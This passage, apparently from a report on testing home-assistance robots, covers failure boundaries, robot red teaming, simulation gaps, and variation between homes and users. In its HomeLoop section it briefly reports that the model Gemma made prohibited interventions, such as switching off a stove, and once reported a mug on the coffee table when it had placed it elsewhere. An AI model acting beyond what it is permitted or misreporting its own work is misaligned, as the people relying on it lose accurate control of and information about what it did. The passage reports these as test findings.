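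The evidence for the second round is also modest. A risk model built from both rounds ranks a failed trial as riskier than a successful one 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model built from the first round alone. Kim also reports 75.4% for 20,000 evenly spread trials, but apparently reuses the score from the first 10,000, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from focusing on the boundary and how much from doubling the number of trials.

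This method can miss small areas of failure inside the safe region. The software scores each part of a factor's range by its average result across all the other factors, so a robot that fails only with a dark cup on a dark counter might still score well for dark cups and for dark counters. The tester therefore still needs to run some trials well inside the boundary.

### How far inside the boundary to stop

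At the 50% line, half of the robot's deliveries fail, so a household that asks for 20 cups of water a day has ten failed deliveries. A dim kitchen may be at the lower limit of the permitted lighting for every delivery, so the robot has to meet its permitted failure rates at that limit, not just on average across the range.

The necessary distance from the line depends on how quickly success improves beyond it. Kim's fitted curve gives these friction coefficients:

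| Success rate | 0.3 kg object | 0.7 kg object |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 98% | 1.68 | 2.09 |

Kim tested friction only up to 1.2, so the larger values are extrapolations. The figures also don't apply directly to the cup robot, because Kim's trials included up to five obstacles, off-centre loads and errors in the arm's joints. But they show how far a 50% line can be from an acceptable limit. With a slope this gentle, restricting friction alone can't make the controller reliable, so the designer would have to improve the gripper or narrow other conditions.

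Suppose the cup robot's response to light is steeper. Tests in dim rooms put its 50% line at 35 lux, and ln(success rate / failure rate) rises by 0.8 for every further 10 lux. The permitted rate of harmless failures is 1 in 50, which requires 98% success. Since ln(0.98/0.02) is about 3.9, the robot needs another 49 lux, or 84 in all. The designer then adds 6 lux for uncertainty in the fitted curve and 10 for errors in the installer's light meter:

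35 + 49 + 6 + 10 = 100 lux

The limit is therefore 65 lux above the 50% line. If the light can fade between checks, for instance as a bulb ages, the designer also adds an allowance for this.

The fitted curve may be wrong far from the boundary. Success might level off at 96% however bright the room is, in which case no lighting limit would achieve 98%. Trials near the 50% line provide little evidence about this, so after the first round the tester should run most trials where the curve predicts about 98% success. The maker then tests the limit itself. With no failures in 150 deliveries at 100 lux, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 50.

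Spills and collisions each need their own curve, with the strictest curve setting the limit, because moving away from the success boundary doesn't always reduce every kind of harm. In Kim's trials, running out of time was the most common failure at most lower friction levels. At friction above about 0.77, where the arm could grip more firmly, collisions with obstacles became the most common, at 43% of failures.

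### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable way for a robot to fail. The tester lists small disturbances that could happen at each moment of a simulated delivery, such as a late camera image or a movement of the person's hand, and gives each one a probability. A learning algorithm then chooses the disturbances in many simulated deliveries. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it gradually finds more likely ways for the robot to fail.

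Suppose a hard knock to the cup happens once in 10,000 deliveries and always causes a spill. The algorithm might find another spill that happens only when a lamp flickers (1 in 10 deliveries), an image arrives late (1 in 20) and a hand reaches out (1 in 5). If these are independent, they coincide once in 1,000 deliveries. The combination is ten times as likely as the knock, so the maker should deal with it first, even though none of its parts looks dangerous.

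Kim describes this technique as effective for autonomous driving and better suited to sequences of events than to fixed conditions such as friction. Its results depend on the assumed probabilities, and few makers know how often a lamp flickers in people's homes. It also can't give an overall failure rate, because it finds individual routes to failure and may miss others.

### Red teaming with objects and images

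In *red teaming*, the tester acts as an opponent and looks for conditions, likely or not, that make the robot fail. Two teams have checked automated red teaming on real robots.

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that a robot's control policy handles poorly. Their software starts with a 3D model of an object that the robot handles well. A vision-language model or a person picks points on its surface, and the software moves them slightly to create altered shapes. It tests the unchanged policy on each shape in simulation, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and alters them again. Across 22 household objects, the search reduced grasping success by an average of 76%. Random alterations of the same points reduced it by 65%, so even a crude search would have exposed much of the weakness.

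Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes. A real arm inserted the original USB plug in 90% of trials, one altered plug in 22.5% and another in 55%, with 40 trials for each altered plug. Success at grasping a mustard bottle fell from 80% to 30%, and at grasping a screwdriver from 90% to 35%. Retraining in simulation on an altered plug raised real success to 90% for one plug and 82.5% for the other. But each retrained policy was tested on the same shape it was retrained on, so it might still fail on a third plug.

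For the cup robot, the search could vary the taper of the sides, the thickness of the rim and the shape of the handle within the permitted sizes. If a shape made the robot fail, the search wouldn't show how common that shape is, so someone would have to check whether shops sell cups like it.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, searched for troublesome scenes by editing photographs from the start of normal trials. They had an image generator make one change to each, such as altering the lighting or adding a person beside the table. Their software measured how far each edited image was from normal images in the policy's internal representation, and flagged those beyond a threshold. If the robot normally succeeded 65% of the time, the team set the threshold so that it flagged 35% of unedited images. They then used the share of edited images flagged for each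 change as the predicted failure rate for that change.

Majumdar and colleagues checked these predictions with more than 500 real trials of two policies under 12 changed conditions. The predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower success more than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's real success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. Adding training data from the three conditions with the lowest predicted success raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

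An average error of 10 or 19 points is acceptable for deciding what to test first, but much too large for checking a permitted failure rate of 1 in 50. The method also uses only the opening images, so it can't detect a slippery cup that looks like a dry one, or anything that goes wrong later in the delivery.

### What simulation predicts about real failures

Simulated success rates can be informative. Goel and colleagues' two altered plugs had success rates of 25% and 45% in simulation, close to the 22.5% and 55% measured with the real arm. X Square Robot adjusted its simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres under the same commands, and reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores.

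A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a high value doesn't mean the scores are equal. Policies that scored 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 60%, 50% and 40% in reality would have a perfect correlation of 1. A maker could use such a simulator to choose the best policy, but not to claim that the policy works 90% of the time.

Simulation predicts harm less reliably than it predicts task success. *MANIGUARD* compares three policies on a simulated and a real Franka arm in four matched settings, with 30 runs per policy in each setting on each arm. Across the 12 pairs of results, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for safety violations, although the same kinds of accident happened on both arms, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only roughly, and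 a person judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones. With 30 runs, a true violation rate of 20% could easily appear as 10% or 30%. The result therefore doesn't rule out predicting harm in simulation, but a maker can't rely on simulated violation rates without checking them against real runs.

Some simulators fail to reproduce even a policy's normal performance. Kim trained the model GR00T N1.6 on one group of LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded 97.65% of the time. The same trained model failed all 68 RoboGate scenarios, including the easy ones, while the scripted controller completed them all. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators, but the objects and scenes also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. Before using a simulator for edge tests, the maker of the cup robot should check that the policy succeeds about as often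 in a simulated kitchen as in the real one it copies.

A learned *world model* is a possible alternative to a hand-built simulator. This neural network takes an image and a series of robot commands and generates a video of what happens next. The maker could run a policy inside it without modelling every cup and kitchen by hand. But *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that recordings of robots mostly contain successful demonstrations. A network trained on few examples of dropped cups may generate a video in which a bad grasp holds.

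As a remedy, Tu and colleagues alter the commands from successful demonstrations by shifting the hand's position or changing when the gripper opens and closes. The world model then generates several videos of the result. No recording exists of what would have happened, so one scoring system checks whether the robot's movement fits the commands, and another checks whether the contact and motion look physically plausible. Training favours the videos with higher scores. Tu and colleagues report that the resulting model is useful for evaluating policies.

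At the edge of a robot's operating range, checking whether a world model's video looks realistic is a limited test. When a gripper barely holds a wet cup, videos of the cup slipping and of it staying put can both look realistic. The maker needs to know how often the cup slips, and only recordings of real attempts can show this. World models can suggest failures worth testing, but there is not yet a good basis for using them to set a permitted failure rate.

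### Which edge tests have to be physical

Simulation is most useful for tests that are numerous, mainly visual or likely to damage the robot. Lee and colleagues give the last of these as a reason for their simulated tests of worn and overloaded arms, and warn that better task success in their experiments is no guarantee of safety. Physical tests are necessary where the result depends on friction, liquid or contact with a body. For the cup robot, the work might be divided like this:

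| Edge condition | Simulation or edited images | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera views, cup positions and room colours | Thousands of combinations | The worst ones found, and a random sample of the rest |
| Dim rooms and glare | Ranking of lighting conditions | Real lamps and windows at the permitted limits |
| Unusual cup shapes | Search for shapes that cause failure | Printed copies and similar cups from shops |
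| Lowest friction, heaviest cup | Rough location of the boundary | Real cups at the limit, including damp ones just beyond it |
| Hard stop with a full cup | Choice of the arm positions to test | Cold water, on the complete robot |
| A foot or hand in the robot's path | Search for dangerous timings | An instrumented dummy |
| Worn gears and weak motors | Severe wear | Wear up to the limit for repair |

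The random sample in the first row is meant to catch failures that the simulator misses. Suppose the tester picks 60 deliveries at random from those that succeeded in simulation and repeats them with the real robot. If all 60 succeed, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of such deliveries that would fail in reality. That bound is too high for a permitted failure rate of 1 in 50, so the maker would need at least 150 successful repeats before relying on simulation for the rest.

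## Allowing for differences between homes

A robot can pass every edge test in its maker's kitchen and still fail in a customer's, where the counter, floor, lamps and cups all differ at once. The maker therefore has to test in many homes, and the number of homes can matter more than the number of test deliveries.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure ran such a test with Helix 2.5 and published the results on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026). The robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. Figure had trained it on these chores elsewhere and collected no data in the 30 homes, so it was doing familiar chores in new rooms with new objects.

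박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, describes the procedure. Figure used a separate version of the network for each chore and did not change it from home to home. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding in advance, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The robot used each home's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, put down the towels without straightening them and rumpled the bedding, instead of restoring a fixed arrangement.

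A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a safety intervention, and there was no partial credit.

| Chore | Required result | Time limit | Successes with pretraining | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Four towels folded, corners within an inch, all in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
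| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Both versions learned the chores from the same data, but one had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Infobae reports that the evaluations were blind. It also reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much data for the chore, matched the success rate of Figure's previous model, which had trained on data from the site where it was tested. Figure's text gives the success rate without pretraining as 9%, but 박정환 points out that 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3%.

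Scoring whole chores penalizes longer ones. If the robot's success with each toy were independent, a 40% chance of clearing all 14 toys would mean about a 94% chance with each toy. The same calculation for four towels gives about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore be more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, even though it scored lower on the toys.

According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Figure's leaders said the robot recorded a success in every home. This is weak evidence that it works reliably in all of them. If its true success rate in a home were 20%, it would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 trials there. Neither 爱范儿 nor Infobae gives the results or the number of trials for each home, or the number of safety interventions, so the robot may have succeeded about half the time everywhere, or nearly always in some homes and rarely in others.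 爱范儿 adds that rented homes may lack everyday clutter, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable in the sofa.

### How many independent trials the 420 are worth

Two trials in the same home have the same bed, lamps and gap beside the wall. If the duvet catches on the headboard once, it will probably catch again, so another trial there adds less information than a trial in a new home.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how closely results from the same home resemble each other. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. If p is the overall success rate, each result has a variance of p(1 − p). With m trials in a home, the variance of the number of successes is the sum of m such terms, plus a shared term of ρp(1 − p) for each trial paired with each of the m − 1 others:

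m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the trials were independent, the variance would be just the term in front of the square brackets. The factor inside the brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would have the same variance.

Suppose Figure spread its trials evenly, 14 to a home, and ρ was 0.2. Both inputs are assumptions. The spread can't have been perfectly even for each chore, because 140 trials don't divide equally among 30 homes. With these inputs, the design effect is:

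1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6

The 420 trials then give about as much information as 117 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate widens from ±4.7 to ±9.0 percentage points, or about 47% to 65%. Other values of ρ give the results below.

| ρ | Standard deviation of success rates between homes | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1 | 420 | ±4.7 points |
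| 0.05 | 11 points | 1.65 | 255 | ±6.1 points |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 3.6 | 117 | ±9.0 points |
| 0.4 | 31 points | 6.2 | 68 | ±11.8 points |

The second column helps readers judge which value of ρ is plausible. If ρ is 0.2, a success rate of 34% in one home and 78% in another would not be unusual. The benefit of pretraining is too large to be in doubt at any of these values. The 56% success rate is much less certain as a prediction for other homes, even before accounting for all 30 homes being rentals in one region.

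Running more trials in the same homes soon stops helping much. The equivalent number of independent trials can't exceed the number of homes divided by ρ, however many trials the maker runs. For 30 homes and a ρ of 0.2, that limit is 150, and 14 trials per home are already equivalent to about 117.

### From one simulated house to ten others

In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a test in a single house can be. Their simulated homes contain a robot, residents and networked devices such as smoke alarms. An AI model decides what to do, and conventional software carries out the movements. They tested the model Gemma 4 31B on 20 tasks in a main house, then in ten more homes based on real Swiss floor plans.

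The team found 191 suitable pairs of home and task, and kept the 174 that a scripted program could complete. Gemma passed 73 of these, or 42.0%. Its results in the main house, weighted to match the same mix of tasks, predicted 60.3%. That prediction uses only one run of each task, so a lucky pass in the main house could count up to ten times. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Gemma's two runs in the main house had the same outcome on 19 of the 20 tasks.

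Gemma also made prohibited interventions in 15 of the 174 runs in the new homes, compared with none in the main-house run. When a smoke alarm went off because a resident was cooking, it left the stove on in the main house but switched it off in seven of the eight other homes where the team ran this task. A maker that tested only in the main house would have recorded no prohibited interventions.

Some failures had ordinary causes. Gemma had to move a mug from an office to a coffee table, but in two of the homes the office was dark and the vision software did not report the mug. In one of these homes, Gemma eventually turned the light on, but then put the mug on the dining table and reported that it was on the coffee table.

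The simulated robot never drops or spills anything, so these results come from differences in what the model saw and decided. A real robot would also have to cope with unfamiliar floors, handles and cups. The study of new homes tested only one model, and other models' performance might fall by a larger or smaller amount.

### Training in more kitchens

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 improved steadily as the number of training environments grew, so training a robot in more homes can probably make it less sensitive to differences between them. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) has 2,500 simulated kitchens for training and ten others, with different appliances, fittings and surfaces, for testing.

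The 2,500 kitchens have only 50 floor plans, taken from American property listings, each combined with 50 sets of fittings and finishes. Similarly, a maker that films one flat with 50 sets of cupboard doors would have footage of only one floor plan.

Even training data from 2,500 kitchens was not enough for longer tasks. In the test kitchens, a model trained on all of it succeeded in 41.9% of single-skill tasks, such as opening a drawer, but in almost none of the tasks that combined several skills. Bringing a cup of water also combines several skills. Adding 50 demonstrations of each task from the test kitchens raised average success across all tasks from 15.1% to 35.9%.

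A maker might therefore collect demonstrations in each customer's home. This could help a weak policy considerably, but each home would then have a different policy that the maker had not tested in its main trials. Every adapted robot would need its own tests before anyone relied on it.

### Choosing the test homes

To estimate the average success rate, the maker of the cup robot should draw homes at random from those its customers are likely to live in. Employees' homes may be newer flats with brighter kitchens and fewer walking frames. The maker should also record how many homes it rejected and why, because a 98% success rate would mean little to most buyers if the operating range excluded nine homes in ten. In the full HomeLoop collection, only about two thirds of the pairs of home and task suited the simulated robot.

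To find problems, the maker should instead choose homes that differ as much as possible. ElMallah and colleagues describe each floor plan by its floor area and its number of rooms, windows and doors. They sort the plans into groups, for example by number of bedrooms. They then go to the group with the fewest picks so far and choose the plan least like any already picked. The maker could do the same with floor type, counter height and evening light. This method over-represents unusual homes, so the maker should not use the sample's plain average as its estimate for customers.

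The number of homes matters most for rare harm. The test plan for the cup robot required 30,000 deliveries without a minor injury, and treated them as independent. Suppose instead that one home in 100 has a layout in which the robot runs over someone's foot in one delivery in 100, and that it never does so in other homes. The average rate is 1 in 10,000, exactly at the permitted limit, so the robot should have only a 5% chance of passing. Its real chance depends on how the maker spreads the deliveries:

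| Homes | Deliveries in each | Chance of no injuries in 30,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 61% |
| 300 | 100 | 15% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 6% |

A sample of 50 homes usually contains none with the dangerous layout, in which case no number of deliveries in those homes will reveal it. The 3/n rule also applies to homes. If 300 randomly chosen homes are all free of a problem, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that at most one home in 100 has it, provided the tests in each home were long enough to detect it.

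Few makers can test in 300 homes before the first sale. A maker with access to 50 can use a test room to recreate layouts that might cause failures, such as a narrow gap between the chair and the side table, and put a dummy foot in the robot's way. It can also limit its first sales to homes that closely resemble those in the trial.

### Reporting the worst homes

A robot's average success rate across test homes can be a poor guide to how well it will work in a particular home. The maker should also report the success rate in the tenth of test homes where the robot did worst, and describe what those homes have in common. It should list every home in which the robot broke a safety requirement, because an average would hide a hazard found in only a few homes.

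The lowest score depends partly on luck. If a robot had the same true success rate of 56% in all 30 homes, with 14 trials in each, the worst home would still score 4 out of 14 or lower about 67% of the time. Results in the ten additional HomeLoop homes ranged from 4 passes in 17 runs to 8 in 15, and chance alone could produce that spread.

The tester should therefore return to the lowest-scoring homes, run new trials and report the new results separately. If a home scores badly again, the tester can change one condition at a time, as in the single-factor tests, to find the cause. The maker then has to fix the problem or exclude such homes from the operating range.

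### An acceptance check at installation

The maker's trials can't include every customer's home, so the installer has to run a final check on site. For the cup robot, the installer first measures the doorways, thresholds and evening light, looks at the household's cups and asks about children and pets. If everything is within the operating range and the cameras are within their installation tolerances, the robot makes 20 deliveries to a dummy in the person's usual chair, some of them after dark. It uses the household's cups and starts from where people normally leave them.

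The installer also makes a few requests that the robot should refuse, such as bringing hot tea or the kettle. Gemma's behaviour with the stove is a good reason to repeat these checks in every home, even if the robot passed them every time in the laboratory.

Suppose the robot passes if it completes at least 19 of the 20 deliveries, refuses every excluded request and breaks no safety requirement. The table gives its chance of meeting the delivery target.

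| True success rate in this home | Chance of at least 19 successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| 98% | 94% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 70% | 1% |

This part takes an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes per delivery, including the reset. That is too short to confirm the permitted rate of 1 harmless failure in 50, but usually long enough to identify a home where the robot fails one time in five.

If the robot fails the check, the installer should look for a cause before trying again. Adding a lamp or moving the side table may fix the problem. The installer then runs all 20 deliveries again and records both results. If the robot still fails, the maker should take it back or restrict it to the parts of the home where it works.

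The maker can also combine the results from every installation. After 500 installations, it would have 10,000 deliveries. If ρ were 0.2, these would be equivalent to about 2,080 independent trials, while the same number of deliveries in 30 homes would be equivalent to at most 150. With results from 500 homes, the maker could estimate ρ for its own robot instead of assuming a value.

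## Allowing for differences between users

Limits that suit the dummy used in the installation check, or the average of many test users, can be wrong for an individual user. The dummy sits at one height, keeps its hands still and can't show how close a user wants the robot to come. The user may have a shorter reach, an arm that jerks without warning, or a dislike of machines approaching from the left.

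### What varies, and which limits it affects

| Difference | What it affects | Example with the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Body size and reach | Position of the cup, height of the arm's path | The cup stands 30 cm away and the person can reach only 28 |
| Tremor | Fill level, choice of cup | The robot spills nothing, but the person spills the water while lifting the cup |
| Spasm | Clearance, padding | A hand jerks into the arm before the robot can react |
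| Sensation | Force limits, detection of harm | Someone with no feeling in their legs does not notice the base pressing on a foot |
| Cognition | Anything that relies on instructions | The person stands up to meet the robot |
| Communication | Speed near the person, means of stopping | The person needs several seconds to signal "stop" |
| Preferences that change from day to day | Distance, timing, notifications | A tired person wants the cup closer than yesterday |

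Reach is the easiest of these to turn into a number. Suppose someone can reach 28 centimetres, or 25 on a bad day. If the placement tolerance is 5 centimetres, the robot has to aim to put a cup 20 centimetres away, so that the person can still reach it if it lands 5 centimetres too far. This brings the gripper 10 centimetres closer to the person's hand than in the original design, which leaves less clearance if they have a spasm.

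The time a person needs to stop the robot also matters. At 0.25 metres per second, the base travels 25 centimetres in the second one person takes to shout, and 1.25 metres in the five seconds another needs to select "stop" on a screen with their eyes. The robot should wait at a distance from the second person until they signal it to approach.

Feeding robots have much smaller clearances. Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues* reports that some users have mouths less than an inch wide, and that muscle spasms can occur while the utensil is in the mouth. A fork 1.5 centimetres wide would have 2.5 millimetres to spare on each side of a 2-centimetre opening.

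Spoken warnings offer little protection to someone who misunderstands them. In *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026), a robot guided 81 older adults through physical tests, and a therapist had to step in for 17 of them. Five people walked when they should have stood still, and one, who had some cognitive impairment from a recent stroke, had difficulty understanding the robot. The cup robot can ask people to keep their feet back, but its maker can't count that request as a protective measure.

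### Dressing someone who holds still

In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm. They trained 27 policies in simulation, each for a narrow range of arm poses, then trained a single network to imitate them all. Seventeen people tried the robot with five garments and five arm poses, for a total of 425 trials.

The sleeve covered 86% of the arm's length on average. A trial counted as a success only if the sleeve covered a marker 80% of the way up the upper arm, and 57% of trials succeeded. The same policy had succeeded in all 50 trials on a mannequin, in a pose similar to the easiest of the five. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did worse on people because some participants' arms differed in size or shape from those in the training data, and because people move without meaning to.

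The participants were 19 to 29 years old, and the paper mentions no impairments. They had to keep one arm raised and still, and most had sore arms after 30 trials, so someone with weak muscles might not manage even a few. The 425 trials came from only 17 people. With an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect makes them equivalent to about 73 independent trials.

### Dressing someone who moves

A sleeve hides much of the arm from the camera, so a robot that relies on vision may not notice that an elbow has bent. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added force sensing. They started with a policy trained in simulation and recorded 192 trials in which eight people moved their arms while the robot dressed them. They then retrained the policy on these recordings, using the measured force to adjust how the network processed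 the camera data.

Twelve other people, aged 21 to 39, tested the new policy in 168 trials with two long-sleeved garments and seven arm motions. The remaining 96 of the study's 264 trials tested two older methods. The new policy covered 85% of the arm on average, but its performance depended on the motion:

| Motion | Share of the arm covered |
|---|---|
| Waving | 93% |
| Using a phone, receiving a bottle | 92% |
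| Scratching the head, improvising | 86% |
| Rubbing the nose | 84% |
| Lowering the arm | 60% |

The worst result came when participants let the arm sink, which is the most worrying case for the intended users because people with weak muscles are likely to do the same. Hao and colleagues suggest that the garment hid almost the whole arm in that position, and that some participants pulled the sleeve and gripper down harder than anyone had in the training data.

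The study reports no participants with mobility impairments. It used large arm motions to stand in for tremor, spasticity (muscles that stiffen or contract involuntarily) and changes of posture. This is a reasonable stress test of the cloth and the camera, but a healthy person can stop moving when a sleeve catches, and someone having a spasm can't. The robot also took only about one step per second, while a tremor can repeat several times in a second.

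*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, in which software tracks the bare part of the arm just ahead of the sleeve and corrects the robot's path more than 50 times a second. In 36 trials with nine participants, the sleeve covered 88% of the arm on average. The paper again mentions no impairments among the participants, who kept their arms still until the sleeve was over the hand.

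The team also measured how much movement the robot tolerates. People swung their arms through 20 to 100 centimetres, at 0.2 to 1 swings per second. Dressing deteriorated when they swung at least 80 centimetres at 0.8 swings per second or faster. A designer could compare these results with a customer's own movements. But the 150 trials covered 50 combinations of distance and rate, with three trials for each, and even three successes out of three would show only that the success rate is at least about 37%, with 95% confidence.

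### Feeding and the settings one person needs

What people want from a feeding robot can change during a single meal, for example when a friend sits down to talk. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed around such changes, starting from a formative study of 19 care recipients and two community researchers, all with disabilities. Users say or type the change they want, and a language model converts it into an edit to the robot's behaviour tree, a branching plan that determines what the robot does next. Users can also invent gestures to control the robot.

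The home test covered three meals with each of two users. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes it as a five-day deployment with the two community researchers. An occupational therapist who had never used the system also completed a series of adjustments. Jenamani and colleagues report that users successfully adapted the system in every case.

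Unlike the participants in the dressing studies, these users had the impairments the robot is meant for. But the home users had helped to develop it, so a new customer might find it harder to adjust. Six meals are also far too few to establish safety. Even if none of them caused harm, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of harmful meals would be 39%.

Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, studied a single setting, when the robot brings the next bite. A motion sensor on the user's glasses and a microphone against the throat pick up head movements, chewing and speech. A model uses these signals to predict the number of seconds until the next bite. The robot moves towards the mouth if the prediction is at or below a threshold and stops if it is above. A higher threshold makes the robot more assertive.

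One study compared a fixed threshold of 6 seconds for everyone with the best threshold for each person, between 4 and 8 seconds. Accuracy was measured by how often the robot's decisions to move or stop matched those of people who had controlled it with a button. It was 0.668 with the fixed threshold and 0.700 with personal thresholds.

This gain is probably an overestimate. Only six people had controlled the robot themselves, and the team chose each person's best threshold using the same data it used to score that threshold. Picking the best of five settings after the fact will usually produce some improvement, even if people don't really differ. A fairer test would choose each person's threshold from one meal and score it on another.

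The home trial gives a better reason to make the setting adjustable, though it had only two participants. A man with a spinal cord injury chose the least assertive of five levels, and a woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive. Both were satisfied with the timing, but the man tried no other level, so he might have liked the middle one just as well. At the middle level, one participant without impairments complained that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

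### Finding out what people prefer

Choosing settings can be exhausting. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways for ten adults with paralysis to choose a robot's speed, distance and frequency of notifications. Participants watched videos of a mobile arm fetching objects in a kitchen and approaching a seated user.

Comparing every pair of options would have taken 153 choices. Participants had made about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A questionnaire took a little over four minutes. Commenting freely took just over six, but participants rated it as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire.

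A language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a larger distance when approaching from the side. The rules could use only preset options, such as low, medium or high speed. A second model checked that the rules were complete and unambiguous, but not that they matched the person's wishes. The participants and three occupational therapists therefore reviewed the results and mostly approved of them.

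No robot followed these rules around the participants. All of the participants could speak or type, and their average score on a cognitive scale was 33.9 out of 35, so the method hasn't been tested with people who have dementia or can't communicate in words. The rules also stay the same until someone gives new feedback. For the cup robot, a request such as "slower today" could expire overnight, so that one bad day doesn't permanently change the settings.

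### Adjustable settings inside fixed limits

Designers commonly let users adjust a robot's behaviour within outer limits that users can't change. For the cup robot, these might be:

| Setting | What the user can choose | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arm speed near the person | 0.05–0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Distance from hand to cup | 15–30 cm | Never above the lap |
| Amount of water | 150–300 ml | At least 2.5 cm below the rim |
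| Direction of approach | Left, right or front | Never from behind |
| Notifications | At every step or only on arrival | Always an alert after a spill |

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, built this division into a robot's controller. *Hard constraints*, such as a minimum distance from people, come from the designer. A language model generates *soft constraints* from the user's preferences and the surroundings, such as staying out of the line between a diner and the television. Many times a second, the controller chooses the motion u that minimises:

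(u − u_task)² + Σ sᵢ²

Here u_task is the motion the task requires, and sᵢ is the amount by which soft constraint i is violated. Hard constraints have no such term, so they can't be violated.

A soft constraint can give way further than a user would expect. Suppose the task keeps calling for the arm to approach at 0.25 metres per second. The hard limit is 10 centimetres from the person, who has asked for 40. In a simple version of the method, a distance constraint permits an approach speed equal to the distance remaining before the limit, so at distance d the preference permits d − 0.4. While this is below 0.25, the best compromise is halfway between the two speeds:

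u = (0.25 + d − 0.4) / 2 = (d − 0.15) / 2

The speed falls to zero when d is 0.15, so the arm stops 15 centimetres from a person who asked for 40, without breaking the hard limit. If the person needs those 40 centimetres, perhaps because of spasms, the designer should let them set a personal hard limit stricter than the maker's.

Wu and colleagues tested their system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. Across eight scenarios, the robot satisfied all its constraints 66% to 96% of the time, compared with 31% to 46% when it did not adapt. The result was lowest for bathing someone in bed. These figures combine hard and soft constraints, so they don't show how often the robot came too close to a person. The hard limits also depend on the robot detecting people correctly. The user study had five participants per scenario, aged 20 to 26.

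### Who may loosen a limit

Outer limits can frustrate the people they protect. Someone who has drunk hot tea every day for 60 years may not understand why the robot will bring only cold water.

Disability advocates use the phrase "dignity of risk" for the idea that taking reasonable risks is part of an independent life. The law often supports this. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice does not by itself prove that they can't. Overcautious limits also have drawbacks. One of the six disabled diners in Kashyap and colleagues' study often takes her food home from restaurants instead of eating with her friends. If a robot's limits make it useless at the table, people like her still depend on someone else's help.

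However, consent means little if nobody knows the size of the risk, and a maker can't tell users how dangerous an untested setting is. Some users can't judge the risk or report pain, and a person who understands the risk in the morning may be too tired or confused to understand it by evening. Other people may also be at risk, such as a grandchild sitting beside the tea.

Caregivers can speak for some of these users, but they don't feel the effects of the settings they choose. In *Remindful* (2026), a study of reminder software for people with dementia, caregivers configured the system. In one of the two households, a spouse at home and a remote caregiver both used it. A similar arrangement for a robot arm would let a remote caregiver speed up a machine that touches a person who can't object.

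The two sides are easier to reconcile if the maker considers each limit separately. Without the safety factor for frail people, the arm's speed limit would be 0.40 metres per second instead of 0.20. A robust user could reasonably choose the higher limit after a demonstration, provided the maker has tested the robot at that speed. Hot tea can scald other people and the maker has not tested it, so it should remain unavailable. Permissions could work like this:

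| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Anyone in the room |
| Choose a gentler setting | The user or a caregiver |
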